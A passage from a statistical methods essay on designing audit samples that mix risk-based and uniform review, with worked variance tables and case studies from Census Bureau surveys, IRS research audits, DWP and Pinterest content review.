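The US Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey uses a fixed-size sampling method for which this shortcut fails. It sorts companies by industry, state and inclusion probability, then selects along the list so that the sample covers all kinds of company. Thompson explains in *Estimating Variances for the U.S. Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey* that this makes it impossible to derive the joint probabilities from the individual ones alone. In her tests on seven industries, confidence intervals based on a standard variance formula missed the true value far too often, and she recommends a resampling method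 instead.

### Other ways to set a floor

Mixing is one of several ways to keep inclusion probabilities from getting too small. The table compares it with two other methods in the worked example.

| Design | Reviews in high, medium and low band | Largest weight | Standard deviation | The same, if the low band is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-only | 1,500 / 480 / 20 | 45,000 | 0.638 pp | 0.042 pp |
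| Mixture with λ = 0.2 | 1,204 / 420 / 376 | 2,394 | 0.153 pp | 0.045 pp |
| Minimum of 1 in 2,500 | 1,242 / 398 / 360 | 2,500 | 0.157 pp | 0.046 pp |
| Risk-only probabilities to the power ½ | 527 / 895 / 578 | 1,558 | 0.123 pp | 0.033 pp |

To set a minimum probability, the auditor raises every probability below it to that level, then scales down the others to keep the budget at 2,000. The result is almost the same as with the mixture. The main difference is that all the decisions raised to the minimum have the same probability, whereas the mixture still gives the riskier ones among them a higher probability.

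Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest add a constant to every score, which has a similar effect. If inclusion probabilities are proportional to the score plus the constant, the design is exactly a mixture, and the uniform share λ is the constant divided by the sum of the constant and the average score. For example, a constant equal to a quarter of the average score gives a uniform share of 20%.

The US agricultural statistics service combines several sets of probabilities by taking the largest. As Kott and Bailey describe it, each farm has a separate selection probability for each crop and one permanent random number between 0 and 1. The farm enters the sample for every crop whose probability exceeds that number. The samples therefore overlap as much as possible, and a farm's chance of being in at least one of them is the largest of its separate probabilities. An auditor could combine a risk-based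 and a uniform sample in the same way. The combined probability would then be the larger of the two, so the formula for independent samples would be wrong.

Kott and Bailey also recommend including one size measure that is the same for every farm. This keeps the estimates unbiased when a farm grows a crop that is recorded as zero in its records. The uniform part of a mixture likewise keeps estimates unbiased when a decision's risk score is wrongly zero.

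The agricultural service bases its separate probabilities on a farm's size raised to a power below 1, a method called a damped exponent. In the audit, a power of ½ reduces the ratio of the highest to the lowest inclusion probability from 6,750 to about 82. The estimate is more precise than with the mixture, whether or not the low band is clean, because the risk-only design put too many reviews in the high band. But the high band gets only 527 reviews, so the audit finds far fewer errors.

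However, an exponent does not set a fixed minimum probability. Suppose the score gave the low band a probability 100 times smaller than in the risk-only design. With the power ½, the largest weight would rise to about 11,500 and the standard deviation to 0.323 pp. The mixture's standard deviation would be almost unchanged, at 0.156 pp. If the score gave the band a probability of zero, any positive power of it would also be zero. An auditor who distrusts both the size of the risk differences and the claim that some decisions are safe can damp the probabilities first and then mix the result with uniform ones.

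### Averaging within clusters in the Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau's new economic survey gives larger companies higher inclusion probabilities, which led to extreme weights. In *Winsorizing Low Inclusion Probabilities from an Unequal Probability Sample*, Czaplicki and Xiong report that some small companies had weights above 670,000. Size does not predict the survey's results well among the smallest companies, so the design gave very different probabilities to companies that were practically interchangeable.

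Their procedure works within each stratum, which is a group of companies in the same industry and area. A company is eligible if its inclusion probability is no higher than it would be if every company in the stratum had the same chance of selection. The statisticians sort the eligible companies into two to four clusters by size and, in larger strata, also by inclusion probability. They replace each probability in one cluster at the low end with the cluster's average, which leaves the expected sample size unchanged.

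Averaging selection probabilities sharply reduces extreme weights. If one company has a 1 in 670,000 chance of selection and another has a 1 in 700 chance, giving both the average, about 1 in 1,400, cuts the first company's weight by more than 99% and doubles the second's. If the two companies are about equally likely to have any given result, averaging lowers the expected variance, because the sum of the weights for a fixed total probability is smallest when the probabilities are equal.

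Czaplicki and Xiong used a different clustering method depending on how many eligible companies a stratum had.

| Strata | Median weight, before and after | Upper quartile, before and after | Largest weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 eligible companies | 319 → 272 | 753 → 492 | 670,000 → 1,410 |
| 100 or more eligible companies | 246 → 200 | 598 → 260 | 598,000 → 950 |

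In a 2026 paper, Czaplicki and colleagues call this method the Exchangeable Unit Inclusion Probability Average algorithm. They contrast it with capping weights after selection, which biases the estimates. They argue that the method suits surveys with many questions, where no single cap works well for every question, and say it can reduce the variance.

The Census Bureau could easily shrink its largest weights because few companies had them. In the strata with fewer than 100 eligible companies, three quarters of the original weights were at most 753, so companies with extreme weights could be averaged with others that had much higher selection probabilities. In the worked example, 90% of decisions have the extreme weight. Averaging would leave that weight at 45,000, because only the low band would be eligible under the Bureau's rule and all its decisions already have the same probability.

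Merging the low and medium bands would reduce the largest weight to 1,980 by spreading their 500 reviews over 990,000 decisions. The standard deviation would fall to 0.189 pp, but if the low band had no errors it would be 0.134 pp, worse than uniform sampling. The medium band's error rate is ten times the low band's, so the two should not be treated as interchangeable. Averaging selection probabilities is most useful in an audit with a continuous score, where it can remove differences in probability that the score cannot justify. If the whole low-risk group has too few reviews, the auditor has to move some from the riskier groups.

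## Choosing the uniform share

The auditor has to choose λ, the share of the budget that a defensive mixture spreads evenly over all decisions. The best value depends on how many errors the low band contains, which the auditor doesn't know when drawing the sample. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated error rate in the worked example when 0.1% of low-band decisions are wrong and when none are.

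| Uniform share λ | 0.1% of the low band is wrong | The low band is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-only) | 0.638 pp | 0.042 pp |
| 0.1 | 0.207 pp | 0.043 pp |
| 0.2 | 0.153 pp | 0.045 pp |
| 0.5 | 0.107 pp | 0.051 pp |
| 0.8 | 0.096 pp | 0.061 pp |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.118 pp | 0.097 pp |

A small uniform share makes the estimate slightly less precise if the score is right and much more precise if it is wrong. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increases the standard deviation by 3% if the low band is clean and cuts it by two thirds if 0.1% of the band's decisions are wrong. This is because the change cuts the high band's reviews by only about a tenth, from 1,500 to 1,352, but raises the low band's about tenfold, from 20 to 198.

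Each further increase in λ helps less. If 0.1% of the low band is wrong, the standard deviation is lowest near λ = 0.8, and any share between about 0.65 and 0.95 keeps it within 4% of the minimum. Going from there to a fully uniform design makes the estimate less precise in both cases.

### From beliefs about the low band to a share

The estimate is unbiased for every λ, so its mean squared error equals its variance. Each low-band error adds the same amount to that variance, its weight minus one. An auditor who is unsure how many errors the band contains can therefore average over the possibilities, and only the expected number affects the best λ. For example, a 10% chance of 900 errors and a 90% chance of none give the same λ as 90 errors for certain.

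| Expected errors in the low band | Share of the band | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 9 | 0.001% | 0.17 |
| 90 | 0.01% | 0.44 |
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.83 |
| 9,000 | 1% | 0.97 |

The risk-only design is the best mixture only if the auditor expects fewer than about 0.03 errors among the 900,000 low-band decisions. For an auditor who is 99% sure the band has no errors but sees a 1% chance of 900 errors, the best uniform share is still about 17%.

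Auditors who do not want to put probabilities on these cases can instead look for the λ that keeps the standard deviation close to the best possible, however many errors the low band contains. If that number could be anything from 0 to 900, this λ is about 0.43, and the standard deviation is at most 18% higher than with the ideal λ. With λ = 0.2, it could be 59% higher. The answer still depends on the range. If 1% of the band were wrong, which is outside this range, λ = 0.43 would give a standard deviation 42% above the best possible.

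All of this concerns the precision of the estimated error rate. An auditor who also wants to catch errors has a reason to choose a lower λ.

### Rules of thumb and pilot samples

Hesterberg generally used λ between 0.1 and 0.5 in his simulations. He preferred larger values for difficult problems, where the concentrated design may fit badly or one sample is used to answer many questions. Smaller values suited simulations meant mainly to estimate a small probability accurately. He found that results were not very sensitive to λ unless λ was close to zero. Results in the worked example are somewhat more sensitive. If 0.1% of the low band is wrong, the standard deviation halves between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

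Researchers still often fix the share by convention. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, study quantities defined over pairs or larger groups of observations, such as the Gini index of inequality. They use a uniform share of 0.3 in all their experiments. In the audit, that share would give a standard deviation of 0.129 pp if 0.1% of the low band is wrong and 0.046 pp if none of it is.

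Hesterberg also describes a way to choose λ from data. The auditor first draws a small pilot sample, in which decision i has a known inclusion probability qᵢ. The part of the variance that depends on λ is Σ yᵢ/πᵢ(λ), where πᵢ(λ) is the decision's probability under the mixture. The pilot gives an estimate of this sum for any λ:

Estimated sum = Σ 1/(qᵢ × πᵢ(λ)), over the errors found in the pilot

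The estimate is unbiased for the same reason that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is. The auditor calculates it for a grid of λ values, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

Hesterberg warns that using pilot data to select the design with the lowest estimated variance introduces some bias, especially when the auditor can choose among very flexible designs. With enough flexibility, the selected design would draw only the observations already in the pilot. Tuning only the uniform share limits this problem because it is a single number.

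The search is easy because the variance is a convex function of the mixture weights, as He and Owen (2014) prove in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, so it cannot get stuck at a value that is only locally best. In the audit, convexity follows because each πᵢ(λ) is linear in λ, the reciprocal of a positive linear function is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The result holds for any number of components, so an auditor with two competing risk scores could mix both with a uniform design and search over all the shares together.

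In their examples, He and Owen first run a pilot to estimate the best weights, then draw a second sample to produce the estimate. They also consider equal shares reasonable when there are only a few components. Equal shares in the audit mean λ = 0.5, which keeps the variance to at most about twice that of the better of the risk-based and uniform designs. No other share guarantees a bound this low without information about the errors.

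Choosing λ from a pilot does not bias the error rate estimated from the main sample if the auditor fixes λ before drawing that sample. The main sample's inclusion probabilities are then known, whatever the pilot found. Choosing a cap on the weights after seeing the main sample's results can bias the estimate.

### Robust active sampling

Li and colleagues developed the most complete method for tuning the mix. They start from active sampling, which collects more labels where a predictive model is uncertain. With fᵢ for the model's prediction, their estimator of an average is:

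Estimate = (1/N) × Σ [fᵢ + Iᵢ × (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ]

This is the difference estimator, which becomes the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when every prediction is zero. Predictions barely improve the estimate in the worked example, so the audit figures below use zero for all of them.

The method then takes four steps.

1. The analyst chooses a path from the active design to the uniform one that keeps the expected number of labels fixed. A number ρ between 0 and 1 gives the position on the path.
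2. The analyst estimates an error function, which is the expected squared gap between outcome and prediction for each item. The data can come from past labels or from a burn-in period at the start, which counts towards the budget. In the audit, the error function is the probability pᵢ that a decision is wrong.
3. For each ρ on a grid, the analyst divides every item's estimated squared error by its sampling probability and adds up the results. The ρ with the smallest sum has the lowest estimated variance.
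4. To guard against a poor error function, the analyst can repeat the third step under the worst misjudgement within a chosen limit, and pick the ρ for which that worst case is least bad.

#### Linear and geometric paths

The linear path is the defensive mixture, with ρ in the role of λ. The geometric path multiplies powers of the two probabilities:

πᵢ ∝ (risk-based πᵢ)^(1−ρ) × (uniform πᵢ)^ρ

The uniform probability is the same for every decision, so this amounts to raising the risk-based probabilities to the power 1 − ρ and rescaling them. The US agricultural service uses the same damped exponent for its farm surveys.

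Li and colleagues compared the linear path, the geometric path and one that averages square roots. The geometric path gave the largest effective sample size on their election-survey data, and they recommend it as the default. In the worked example, the geometric path at ρ = 0.7 also gives a lower standard deviation than a linear mix at λ = 0.5, with 0.093 pp if 0.1% of the low band is wrong and 0.043 pp if none of it is. But the geometric path, like any damped exponent, leaves a risk-based probability of zero at zero until the path reaches the uniform distribution. The other two paths raise it above zero, which protects against a score that wrongly assigns some decisions no risk.

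#### Where plain tuning fails

The third step compares designs by their estimated variance, so it cannot correct a mistake that the design and the error function share. Li and colleagues prove this for a common choice, the square-root rule applied to estimated risks, in which the sampling probabilities are proportional to the estimated size of the error. No other design with the same budget has a lower estimated variance, so the tuning always returns ρ = 0, however bad the estimates are.

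The same thing happens if the audited organisation uses its own belief as the error function. The low band has an estimated risk of zero, so it drops out of the sum, leaving only the high and medium bands. Both lose reviews as λ rises, so the risk-only design comes out best in the calculation.

#### The minimax version

The fourth step deals with this by adding an unknown error εᵢ to each estimated squared error. Li and colleagues limit these errors by requiring that the square root of Σ εᵢ² be at most c. Within that limit, the damage is greatest when εᵢ is proportional to the decision's weight. For a given λ, the worst case is therefore:

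Worst case = Σ (estimated squared error)/πᵢ(λ) + c × √Σ (1/πᵢ(λ)²)

The last term penalises large weights even where the model predicts no errors. It vanishes when c is zero, and increasing c moves the chosen design closer to uniform sampling.

Suppose the organisation estimates the risks in the high and medium bands correctly but puts the low band's risk at zero. If the true risk there is 0.1%, the size of the misjudgement is √(900,000 × 0.001²), or about 0.95. With c = 0.95, the minimax calculation on the linear path gives λ = 0.82, almost exactly the best value. With c = 0.095 it gives 0.44, and with c = 0.0095 it gives 0.17, which were the best shares for 90 and 9 expected errors respectively. Setting c is therefore another way of stating how many errors the low band might contain.

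Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-back labelled data. They acknowledge that this procedure is sensitive to the limits placed on the misjudgement, and that a poor choice can make the design too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

#### The claim that it is never worse than uniform sampling

Li and colleagues state in a theorem that robust sampling is never worse than either uniform or active sampling. Both designs lie on the path, so the best point on the path has a variance no higher than that of either design. If the best point is unique and lies strictly between the two, its variance is lower than both of theirs.

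The analyst has to find that point, and the theorem assumes that the estimated ρ converges to the best one as the data grow. Li and colleagues prove that it does if the estimated error function converges to the true one, the best ρ is unique, and the sampling probabilities stay above a fixed positive limit. They also show that the best ρ is unique on the linear and geometric paths. The condition on the error function is harder to meet. An audit that puts the low band's risk at zero does not meet it, and would have a standard deviation of 0.638 pp, more than five times that of uniform sampling.

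The theorem also does not cover the minimax version, which is supported by experiments. The defensive mixture's variance is at most about 1/λ times that of uniform sampling, for any sample size and any score. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's because it allows the mixture to be worse than uniform sampling.

### Experiments with surveys and language models

In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey conducted after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate what share of people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. A neural network predicted each answer from the respondent's characteristics. When the network had little training data, its uncertainty estimates were poor, and active sampling gave a smaller and much less stable effective sample size than uniform sampling. The robust method did better than both.

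They then varied the length of the burn-in period. With few burn-in labels, active sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling, and it became the better of the two only as the burn-in grew. The robust method was at least as good as either at every length tested. Its designs were close to uniform sampling when burn-in data were scarce and moved towards active sampling as the data accumulated. An experiment with US census data on age and income gave similar results.

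Their text-annotation experiments are closer to an audit of AI decisions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had labelled each text and given a confidence score for its label. The chance that a human would check a text was proportional to one minus that score, so a text with a confidence of 99% was one-fiftieth as likely to be checked as a text with a confidence of 50%. Language models are often overconfident, so some wrongly labelled texts had tiny sampling probabilities. The tasks were to estimate the share of news articles that lean right, the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems, and the share of headlines containing misinformation. Active sampling often gave wide confidence intervals. The robust method was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and sometimes much better than both.

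Even moderate mistakes in estimating the errors can make active sampling worse than uniform sampling. Li and colleagues generated 7,000 artificial items, with a budget of 1,400 labels. The estimated errors were about half their true size in the middle of the range and about a quarter too large elsewhere. The effective sample size was 1,213 with active sampling and 1,491 with the robust method. When the robust method allowed for misjudgement only where the estimates were too low, its effective sample size rose only to 1,495. An auditor could similarly allow for misjudgement only in the low band, but the small gain suggests that a general limit is usually enough.

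### Less mixing with a better starting design

The best uniform share also depends on the design the auditor mixes with uniform sampling. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method intended to make separate mixing unnecessary. Standard active sampling makes the chance of labelling an item proportional to its uncertainty score. OPAL instead fits a smooth curve that turns scores into probabilities, choosing the curve with the lowest estimated variance within the budget. Smoothing reduces the influence of any single badly estimated score on the design.

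In a simulation with two groups of unequal size, Ma and Candès mixed each design with uniform sampling and chose the share that minimised a measure of variance. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty often needed a substantial uniform share, while OPAL usually did best with none or almost none.

This result calls for some caution. If the variance was measured with the same uncertainty scores that OPAL used in its optimisation, we would expect a share near zero even with bad scores, for the same reason that plain tuning returns ρ = 0 in the proof by Li and colleagues. OPAL's results on real data are stronger evidence, because Ma and Candès could use the true labels there to compare the methods.

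One of these tests used predictions from tissue images to compare how common an aggressive subtype of breast cancer was among Black and white patients. The classifier was poor, and at its default threshold it recognised only 8 of 101 cases in the test set. The comparison method sampled in proportion to uncertainty, with a uniform share of 0.5. Its effective sample size was about equal to the number of labels collected, so the predictions and targeted sampling together gave almost no benefit. OPAL did better, particularly with larger labelling budgets.

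The starting design also matters in the worked example. Suppose the auditor follows the square-root rule but underestimates the low band's risk by a factor of 100, as in the earlier example.

| Design | 0.1% of the low band is wrong | The low band is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-only, λ = 0.2 | 0.153 pp | 0.045 pp |
| Risk-only, λ = 0.5 | 0.107 pp | 0.051 pp |
| Square-root rule with the mistaken risk, λ = 0 | 0.149 pp | 0.030 pp |
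| The same, λ = 0.2 | 0.115 pp | 0.033 pp |
| The same, λ = 0.5 | 0.095 pp | 0.040 pp |

Even with the mistaken risk and no mixing, the square-root rule is slightly more precise than the risk-only design with a 20% uniform share. An auditor estimating the error rate should therefore correct an extreme starting design before deciding how much to mix. Some mixing is still useful, because neither the square-root rule nor OPAL can make up for scores that are far too low across a whole group of decisions.

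### Why the low band defeats tuning

Ma and Candès object that nobody can tune a fixed mixing share in practice, because the labels are unknown. A pilot sample or burn-in period is meant to solve this, but in an audit for rare errors it usually gives no information about the errors that matter most.

Suppose the auditor spends 200 reviews on a pilot with λ = 0.5. About 91 of them fall in the low band, where one decision in a thousand is wrong, so in 91% of such pilots the auditor finds no error there. The low band then adds nothing to the estimated variance, and the auditor would choose λ = 0. In nearly all the other pilots, the auditor finds one low-band error. It stands for about 9,900 errors, eleven times the true number, and leads to a λ of about 0.97. The calculation would therefore almost never give the best value, 0.83.

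Even a full audit gives too little data to set the uniform share. With λ = 0.2, an audit of 2,000 decisions reviews 376 in the low band and has a 69% chance of finding no errors there. An auditor who used those results to set next year's share would usually set it to zero. The next audit would then review only about 20 low-band decisions and have a 98% chance of finding no errors in them. That result would seem to confirm the choice, but the auditor would have removed most of the reviews that could show it to be wrong.

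The auditor would need to find around four errors in the low band to estimate its error rate with a standard deviation of about half the rate itself. That takes 4,000 low-band reviews, twice the whole budget. The shortage of errors also affects cross-validation of the limit c, because the held-back labels rarely include a low-band error. Li and colleagues studied surveys and annotation tasks with much more common outcomes, so a burn-in period could reveal where the model was wrong.

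The auditor should therefore set a minimum for λ from assumptions about the low band, and use data only to raise the share above that minimum. He and Owen recommend a minimum for each component of a mixture because a very small share may yield too few observations to be useful. They prove that with J components and a minimum share of ε each, the variance is at most (1 − ε)/(1 − Jε) times that of the best mixture without minimums. Their theorem covers estimates that also use known averages to reduce the variance, but the same argument works for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when inclusion probabilities are small. With two components and a minimum of 0.1, the factor is 1.125, so the standard deviation is at most about 6% higher than with a perfectly tuned share.

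## What uniform reviews cost in errors found

Raising the uniform share λ improves the estimate but leaves more errors uncorrected, because reviews spread evenly over all decisions rarely find an error. The table shows the expected number of errors found in 2,000 reviews in the worked example.

| Uniform share λ | Errors found in high, medium and low band | All errors found | Reviews that find nothing wrong |
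|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-only) | 150 / 4.8 / 0.02 | 155 | 1,845 |
| 0.1 | 135 / 4.5 / 0.2 | 140 | 1,860 |
| 0.2 | 120 / 4.2 / 0.4 | 125 | 1,875 |
| 0.5 | 76 / 3.3 / 0.9 | 80 | 1,920 |
| 1 (uniform) | 2 / 1.8 / 1.8 | 6 | 1,994 |

The number of errors found falls linearly as the uniform share of reviews rises. A risk-based review has a 7.7% chance of finding an error and a uniform one has a 0.28% chance, so the audit finds about one fewer error for every 13 reviews it switches from risk-based to uniform. Raising the uniform share from 0 to 0.1 means finding 15 fewer errors and cuts the standard deviation by two thirds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 means finding 45 fewer and cuts the standard deviation by only a tenth.

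The loss in errors found also depends on the total number of reviews. With 2,000 reviews, most of those moved to the uniform part would otherwise go to the high band, where one decision in ten is wrong. With 20,000 reviews, the audit could check all 10,000 high-band decisions and have 10,000 reviews left. Uniform reviews would then mostly replace medium-band reviews, which find an error only one time in a hundred.

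### What a low-band review is worth

With λ = 0.2, the low band gets 356 more reviews than under the risk-only design, and these extra reviews find only about 0.4 errors in total. They are still useful for testing the score, because they can reveal errors where it predicts none.

If 1% of decisions in the low band are wrong, the mixture is 80 percentage points more likely than the risk-only design to find at least one of those errors. If finding one led the organisation to correct 1,000 errors it would otherwise have missed, the mixture would gain about 800 corrections on average, compared with the 30 errors it gives up. It would be worth using even if there were only about a 4% chance that the band was that bad.

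Random reviews also supply data for improving the score. Henderson and colleagues explain that the IRS trains one of its main scoring models on its random research audits, not its operational audits. Thomson Reuters' *Machine learning may improve audit efficiency study finds* reports Henderson's warning that a model without random samples can get stuck in "suboptimal feedback loops", selecting too many cases from one area. The IRS may soon have less data of either kind. In the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials say that staff cuts will mean fewer audits, and perhaps too few results to train new models or retrain old ones reliably.

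### An experiment with tax audits

Henderson and colleagues measured this trade-off using the IRS's research audits for 2006 to 2014, in which examiners had already established how much each taxpayer misreported. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. It then received the tax adjustments for those returns and had to estimate the average adjustment over the whole pool. The results arrived a year late, roughly as they do in practice, so every method selected at random for the first two years. Henderson and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the returns.

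Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), works as follows.

1. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts the adjustment for each return from 500 items of information.
2. The method selects a set number of returns with the highest predictions. It draws the rest of the budget, k returns, at random.
3. It converts the predictions into scores with a curve that preserves their order. A parameter, α, sets how steep the curve is. A low α makes the scores nearly equal, and a high α favours the riskiest returns.
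4. It groups returns with similar scores into bins of at least k returns each, so no bin can run out.
5. It gives each bin a probability, q, proportional to the bin's average score. For each of the k selections, it draws a bin with these probabilities and then picks a return from that bin at random.

A return in a bin of m returns therefore has an inclusion probability of k × q/m, which is all the Horvitz–Thompson estimator needs. The analyst can limit the weights by setting a minimum for q, which Henderson and colleagues call the trim. If k is 600, a bin of 5,000 returns with a minimum of 5% gets at least 30 reviews on average, and no return in it has a weight above 167. In the worked example, a minimum of 18.8% would give the low band 376 reviews, the same number as a uniform share of 20%.

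The main baseline was a greedy method that always selects the highest predictions. A variant replaced some of those selections with random ones and could estimate the average adjustment either from the random selections alone or from the model's predictions.

| Method | Revenue found | Bias | Standard deviation | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS-1 | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
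| ABS-2 | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy with random part, estimate from random part only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Greedy with random part, estimate from model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy, estimate from model | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Revenue is the total over all years, and bias and standard deviation are percentages of the true average adjustment. ABS-1 and ABS-2 are two settings of the same method. An audit counts as "no change" if the adjustment is below $200.

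All the methods that targeted risk found more than three times as much revenue as random selection. The confidence intervals for their revenue overlap, so the $3.1 million gap between the greedy method and ABS-2 may be partly due to chance. ABS also gave a more precise estimate than the random part alone, for the same reason combined weights help in the worked example.

Henderson and colleagues write that ABS-1 reduced the "variance" by 16% compared with the random part alone and ABS-2 by 35%, and that ABS-2's variance was 1.7 times that of a fully random sample. These figures match the standard deviations in the table. The actual variance was about 31% lower for ABS-1 and 57% lower for ABS-2, and ABS-2's was about 2.8 times that of the fully random sample. ABS-2's 600 audits therefore estimated the average about as precisely as roughly 216 random audits would.

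The model-based estimate with a random part had the lowest root mean squared error, at about 10%, compared with about 15% for the fully random sample and about 25% for ABS-2. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model did well because it reused information from earlier years, which ABS does not. Requiring an unbiased estimate, as they do, therefore makes a single year's figure less accurate. If the biases stayed constant and the yearly errors were independent, ABS-2 would need to be averaged over about 15 years to become more accurate than the model-based estimate.

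The study has limits as a guide to auditing automated decisions. It concerns taxpayers' returns and measures dollars, which vary far more from case to case than a yes-or-no error. Its "population" was itself a stratified sample, reweighted to represent all taxpayers. Reviews covered up to 6% of that pool, compared with 0.2% of decisions in the worked example, so the study did not test the extreme weights that could arise among all of the more than 200 million returns. The table also shows only the best of a larger set of settings, whereas an agency would have to choose its settings in advance.

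### Trading errors found against precision directly

Four of the researchers went on to look for a design that balances the two aims in a single formula. Chugg, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, would ideally maximise the expected reward minus a multiple of the estimate's variance. For batches of fixed size, the variance depends on joint inclusion probabilities, which makes the problem intractable. They replace the variance with entropy, a measure of how evenly a design spreads its selections. For a single selection, the solution is:

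Chance of selection ∝ exp(predicted reward/β)

A large β brings the design close to uniform sampling, while a small β concentrates it on the highest predictions. To draw a batch, the method multiplies the selection probabilities by the number of selections, caps them at 1, and recalculates those below the cap. Chugg and colleagues report that such designs can give a better trade-off than ABS and other existing methods on four datasets. The estimates are only nearly unbiased because the fast procedure for drawing a batch does not exactly reproduce the intended probabilities.

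The formula gives even a case with a predicted reward of zero some chance of selection. A second version multiplies the right-hand side by the prediction, which keeps it closer to sampling in proportion to predicted reward. Like a damped exponent, this version never selects a case with a prediction of zero.

With independent selection, the variance is simple enough to use directly. Write pᵢ for the probability that decision i is wrong. The auditor maximises Σ πᵢpᵢ − μ × Σ pᵢ/πᵢ within the budget, where μ sets the importance of precision. At the maximum, pᵢ + μpᵢ/πᵢ² has the same value, κ, for every decision, so:

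πᵢ = √(μ × pᵢ/(κ − pᵢ))

If μ is very large, this becomes the square-root rule, and as μ shrinks, more of the reviews go to the high band. The table compares three designs that each find about 125 errors in the worked example.

| Design | Reviews in high, medium and low band | Standard deviation | The same, if the low band is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with λ = 0.2 | 1,204 / 420 / 376 | 0.153 pp | 0.045 pp |
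| Entropy formula | 1,233 / 105 / 662 | 0.141 pp | 0.088 pp |
| Direct trade-off | 1,225 / 193 / 582 | 0.135 pp | 0.065 pp |

If the auditor knows the risks, the direct trade-off gives the lowest possible standard deviation for that number of errors. The mixture's standard deviation is about 13% higher, but the mixture is the most precise of the three if the low band turns out to have no errors. The entropy formula gives the medium band few reviews because it responds to absolute differences in risk, and 1% is much closer to 0.1% than to 10%. An auditor would gain little here by replacing the simple mixture with either formula.

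### Random and targeted review in practice

The IRS has since changed its research audits to include both kinds of selection. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes the new process, which the IRS first tried on returns for 2019. AI models score each return for its risk of misreporting and the amount of tax at stake. The IRS draws 1,500 returns (37.5% of the total) at random within subgroups, so that every return has a chance of selection. It then chooses another 2,500 from the rest, favouring those likely to lead to a large tax change. For 2020, the IRS drew only the random part because of a pandemic backlog.

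These 4,000 audits replaced a programme that had examined 12,500 to 14,200 returns a year between 2007 and 2014. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain. The number of sampled returns claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. To compensate, the IRS is exploring ways to combine research audits with operational ones, much as Henderson and colleagues proposed. But weighting alone cannot make the combined estimate unbiased unless the selection probabilities for the operational audits are known.

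By August 2025, the IRS had documented how its sampling models work, but GAO still considered the IRS's plan for evaluating the new process incomplete. GAO lists measures from the plan, including the number of audits that led to no change and the size of the tax changes. A random sample will always look poor on these measures because its main purpose is to produce an estimate.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random cases to check a risk model for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee for review. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk in 2024/25 as a random control group. DWP's fairness assessment of the model reports that the department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants that year, worth £0.8 billion. Without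 the random group, DWP could count the frauds the model caught but could not tell how much better than chance it was. The comparison is less reliable if DWP finds few frauds in that group.

Pinterest faces the same trade-off whenever it starts measuring a new type of violation. Dobi and colleagues sample items by view count and risk score, and they can raise the score to a power to control how strongly sampling favors risky items. For a new policy, they first run the system for a few days with and without the score. They then adjust the power to find more violations while keeping the Kish effective sample size above the level needed for the required precision. In their simulations, the trade-off was reasonable for powers between 0.5 and 2 and worsened sharply above 2.

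Using the Kish size as the limit is cautious when the score is good. In the worked example, an auditor who required a Kish size of 1,000 would reject the mixture with λ = 0.2, although its variance-based size is about 1,190, and would needlessly find fewer errors.

Neither GAO's account of the IRS process nor the Pinterest paper by Dobi and colleagues gives the selection probabilities. GAO reports the sizes of the two samples. The Pinterest paper gives the formula and the power used in production, which is 1, but describes the constant added to each score only as a small positive value below the lowest observed score. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the largest weight in either system, or how far one low-risk error would move its estimate.

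### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

The main objection to random review is that it burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers can see an audit that changes nothing as unfair, and that it can make them less compliant later. Research audits are also more thorough than operational ones, which focus on specific issues. According to TIGTA (2025), the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the IRS treats the share of audits that end in no change as a key measure and plans to use new models to select fewer compliant taxpayers.

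Random audits have also become a larger share of all IRS audits, as Alan Plumley of the agency's research division points out in the Thomson Reuters report. But he adds that the research sample has shrunk by 43%, which weakens the estimates and would be a reason for more random audits.

Targeted reviews also burden innocent people. Even with the greedy method in the tax study, 36.5% of audits, or about 219 out of 600, led to no change. ABS-2 had about 230 such audits, so getting its unbiased estimate took roughly 11 more a year. Selecting everyone at random would have led to about 319.

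In the worked example, a uniform share of 20% raises the number of correct decisions under review only from 1,845 to 1,875, because the budget is fixed. Their distribution across risk bands changes more. The number in the high band falls from 1,350 to about 1,084, while the number in the low band rises from 20 to about 376. People whose cases look risky but were decided correctly are reviewed less often, which some would consider fairer.

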